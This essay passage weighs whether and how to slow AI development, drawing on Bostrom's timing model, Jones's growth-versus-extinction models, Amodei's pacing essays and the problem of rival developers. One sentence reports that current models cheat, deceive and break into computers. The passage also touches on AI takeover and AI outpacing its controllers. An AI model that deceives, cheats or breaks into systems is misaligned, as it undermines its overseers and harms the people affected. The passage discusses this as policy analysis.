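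Bostrom concedes that medical progress without superintelligence could change the result. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 percent, most could expect to live long enough to benefit from a launch fifty years away, and waiting that long for a much safer system might be the best choice. He gives no probability for this, which is an important omission because less powerful AI might help develop such treatments.

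He does not present the paper as a complete case for speed. It leaves out future generations, and a note at the start of the online version says that anyone deciding which timing is best would also have to consider other important factors.

### Growth, wealth and longer lives

Delay also costs money. In an August 2025 interview, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Dario Amodei about the possibility that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. Collison suggested that the biggest risk might then be slowing that growth with slightly wrong regulation. Amodei described the trade-off as accepting 9 percent growth instead of 10 in return for insurance against AI's dangers.

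An economy that grows by 9 percent a year needs about 11 years to reach the size that one growing by 10 percent reaches in 10. After 30 years it is more than three years behind, though it is 13 times as large as when it started. That delay is modest if slower growth reduces the risk as intended. Amodei's comparison does not show that it would, or that growth would fall by only one percentage point.

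In 2014, Paul Christiano had already written a more fundamental reply to arguments like Collison's. He argued that material progress must reach a limit long before humanity's time runs out. If the economy grew by 1 percent a year for 20,000 years, it would become about 10^86 times as large, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Faster growth today therefore makes people richer now and for the next few generations, but it hardly affects distant descendants, who will have reached the limit either way, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever existing. The reply will not persuade anyone who cares mainly about the next few decades, as most people do when they judge other policies.

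Even over those decades, extra wealth may not be worth much danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a model in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but there is a one-in-three chance that they would not survive. If extra money loses its value faster, at a rate economists describe as a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the AI carries a 2 percent risk each year instead of 1 percent, society should not use it at all under either assumption.

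Jones's results depend on how much people value a year of life. Americans today value it at roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as they get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for money. It is time to stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in the first example and 5 in the second. Since the ratio is already about 6, the second AI is too dangerous from the start.

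In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. The next table compares his results, for a risk aversion of 2, with Bostrom's.

| Analysis | What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones | Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
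| Bostrom | 20 more years of life | 33% |
| Bostrom | A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |

Going from 10 percent growth to unlimited wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Halving the death rate makes the acceptable risk nearly six times as high. Lives saved by medicine and lives lost to extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Accelerationists therefore have a much better case when they talk about cures than about economic growth. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)*, discussed earlier, put the acceptable risk at 0.28 percent, so reasonable-looking models can disagree by a factor of more than 300.

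All the limits in the table compare using AI now with never using it, so they do not justify accepting a 29 percent risk if a few more years of work could halve it. Jones himself says it may be best to delay until the risk can go no lower. Small changes to models like his can also reverse their conclusions. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model and added decisions about pausing. In 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that after he corrected it, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

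Safety can also cost money instead of time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

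To allow for spending that works poorly, Jones then ran his model many times with different values for the size of the risk, the share of it that money could remove, and how effectively the money would be spent. With no value placed on future generations, the best amount to spend averaged more than 8 percent of output a year, and at least 1 percent was worthwhile in most cases. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and the research ineffective.

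A government could lower the risk without making anyone wait by paying for more alignment research or for more people to test models, though much of the argument about (c) treats safety and speed as opposites. The money would still have other uses. Jones also had to guess how much the spending would reduce the risk, and if skilled researchers are scarce, large sums might mostly raise their salaries.

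### What to do with the extra time

A delay is more useful if people learn something during it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might also do great damage, when people learn about the damage only over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, an economy should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because mistakes do more damage as the technology becomes more powerful, which makes it more valuable to learn about the danger first.

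That is the opposite of the usual accelerationist reasoning, which holds that delay forgoes more benefits as AI becomes more powerful. But the model covers how quickly industries adopt a technology, so it supports cautious deployment in hospitals or power grids better than it supports a halt to training. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that companies adopt a technology too fast when they do not bear all the damage it causes, and that a rule applying equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

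Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down because he thinks there is now more to learn. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that people who proposed a pause in 2023 could not say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and break into computers. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

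Bostrom's model leads him to similar advice. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, so safety should improve very quickly for some months and then more slowly. He recommends moving fast until that point and then pausing briefly, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, even speeding up the earlier stage is justified, because those months of rapid progress would come sooner. Amodei would slow down before that point, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and could advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to control it.

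Accelerationists are partly right that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe through use rather than pauses, and a long pause in 2023 would have interrupted that kind of learning. But learning from accidents works only if people survive them and can take the product off the market. The investigation of the Comet crashes made later jets safer, whereas nobody could investigate a successful AI takeover.

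The formula gives a rough test of Amodei's claim. If the risk is 10 percent and *d* is 2 percent a year, a one-year delay has to lower the risk to about 8.2 percent to be worthwhile, and a two-year delay to about 6.4 percent. Bostrom's model gives nearly the same answer for the first year, since at a starting risk of 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research removes about a fifth of the risk annually. Amodei gives no figure for how much the extra time would reduce the risk, but "greatly reduce" would pass the test if it meant cutting the risk in half. The test is easier to pass if one counts lives instead of discounting benefits. The case for pacing depends most on how fast alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and there is little evidence about that so far.

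Amodei favours slowing AI development, but he writes in his November essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He also recognises that waiting can do harm, and says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sam Altman, who also favours slowing down, has acknowledged that safety measures have real drawbacks.

Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so he also objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability, as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice". This is a good reason to distrust any calculation that assumes a value for *p*. It also means that a delay lowers the risk only if developers use it to make better choices.

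Anthropic has tried pacing on a small scale. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It continued smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

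A six-week delay at one company may slow AI progress worldwide by only two or three days, because competitors keep going and the company's own researchers can still make progress on smaller models. The shorter delay reduces the harm as well as the benefit. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, getting those benefits two or three days later would mean roughly 160,000 to 250,000 more deaths. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 40,000. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could plausibly do that, but the delay would give the whole field very little extra time.

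### Rivals who would not wait

The most common practical objection to pacing is that someone else, such as a careless competitor or China, would take the lead. Amodei accepts part of this objection, and he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

A pause could increase the danger if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose that the leading developer can lower its own risk of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent by waiting, but that waiting creates a one in four chance of being overtaken by a rival whose system would have a 30 percent risk. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 30, or 11.25 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent risk without a pause. In this example, the pause makes the world safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in five. The leader's best delay therefore depends on the size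 of its lead, and Bostrom says that leads among the top developers are a few months.

This objection weakens the complaint that delay would lead to deaths, because the two can't both apply at full strength to the same pause. If rivals would build the same AI at almost the same time, patients would get its cures almost on schedule, and one company's pause would do very little harm. If a pause really would delay the cures by years, then rivals are not close behind, and there is time to work on safety. The remaining concern is who would control the technology and how carefully they would build it, and estimates of both *B* and *p* would have to account for that.

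An agreement to slow down together would avoid the race but create other problems, and Bostrom lists several. Some countries might cheat in secret, or accuse others of cheating. An exemption for national security might push the work into military laboratories, where outsiders could see less of it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A global ban strict enough to prevent all of this might also become permanent, and people would never get AI's benefits. He thinks a leading developer giving up some of its own lead has fewer of these dangers, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

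The objection is weakest against a short pause that rival countries can verify. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, the two countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres were idle. Neither country would have to trust the other's intentions, though inspectors might miss smaller or hidden facilities. China would also have its own reason to agree, since a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it.

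Governments are a long way from such an agreement. Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last in his plan and admits that verifying it would be difficult. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but he still wants the United States to keep its export controls, which limit the advanced chips that China can buy. If they work, the controls lengthen American developers' lead, giving them more time that they could spend on safety without being overtaken. They also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow down is meant to keep it behind.
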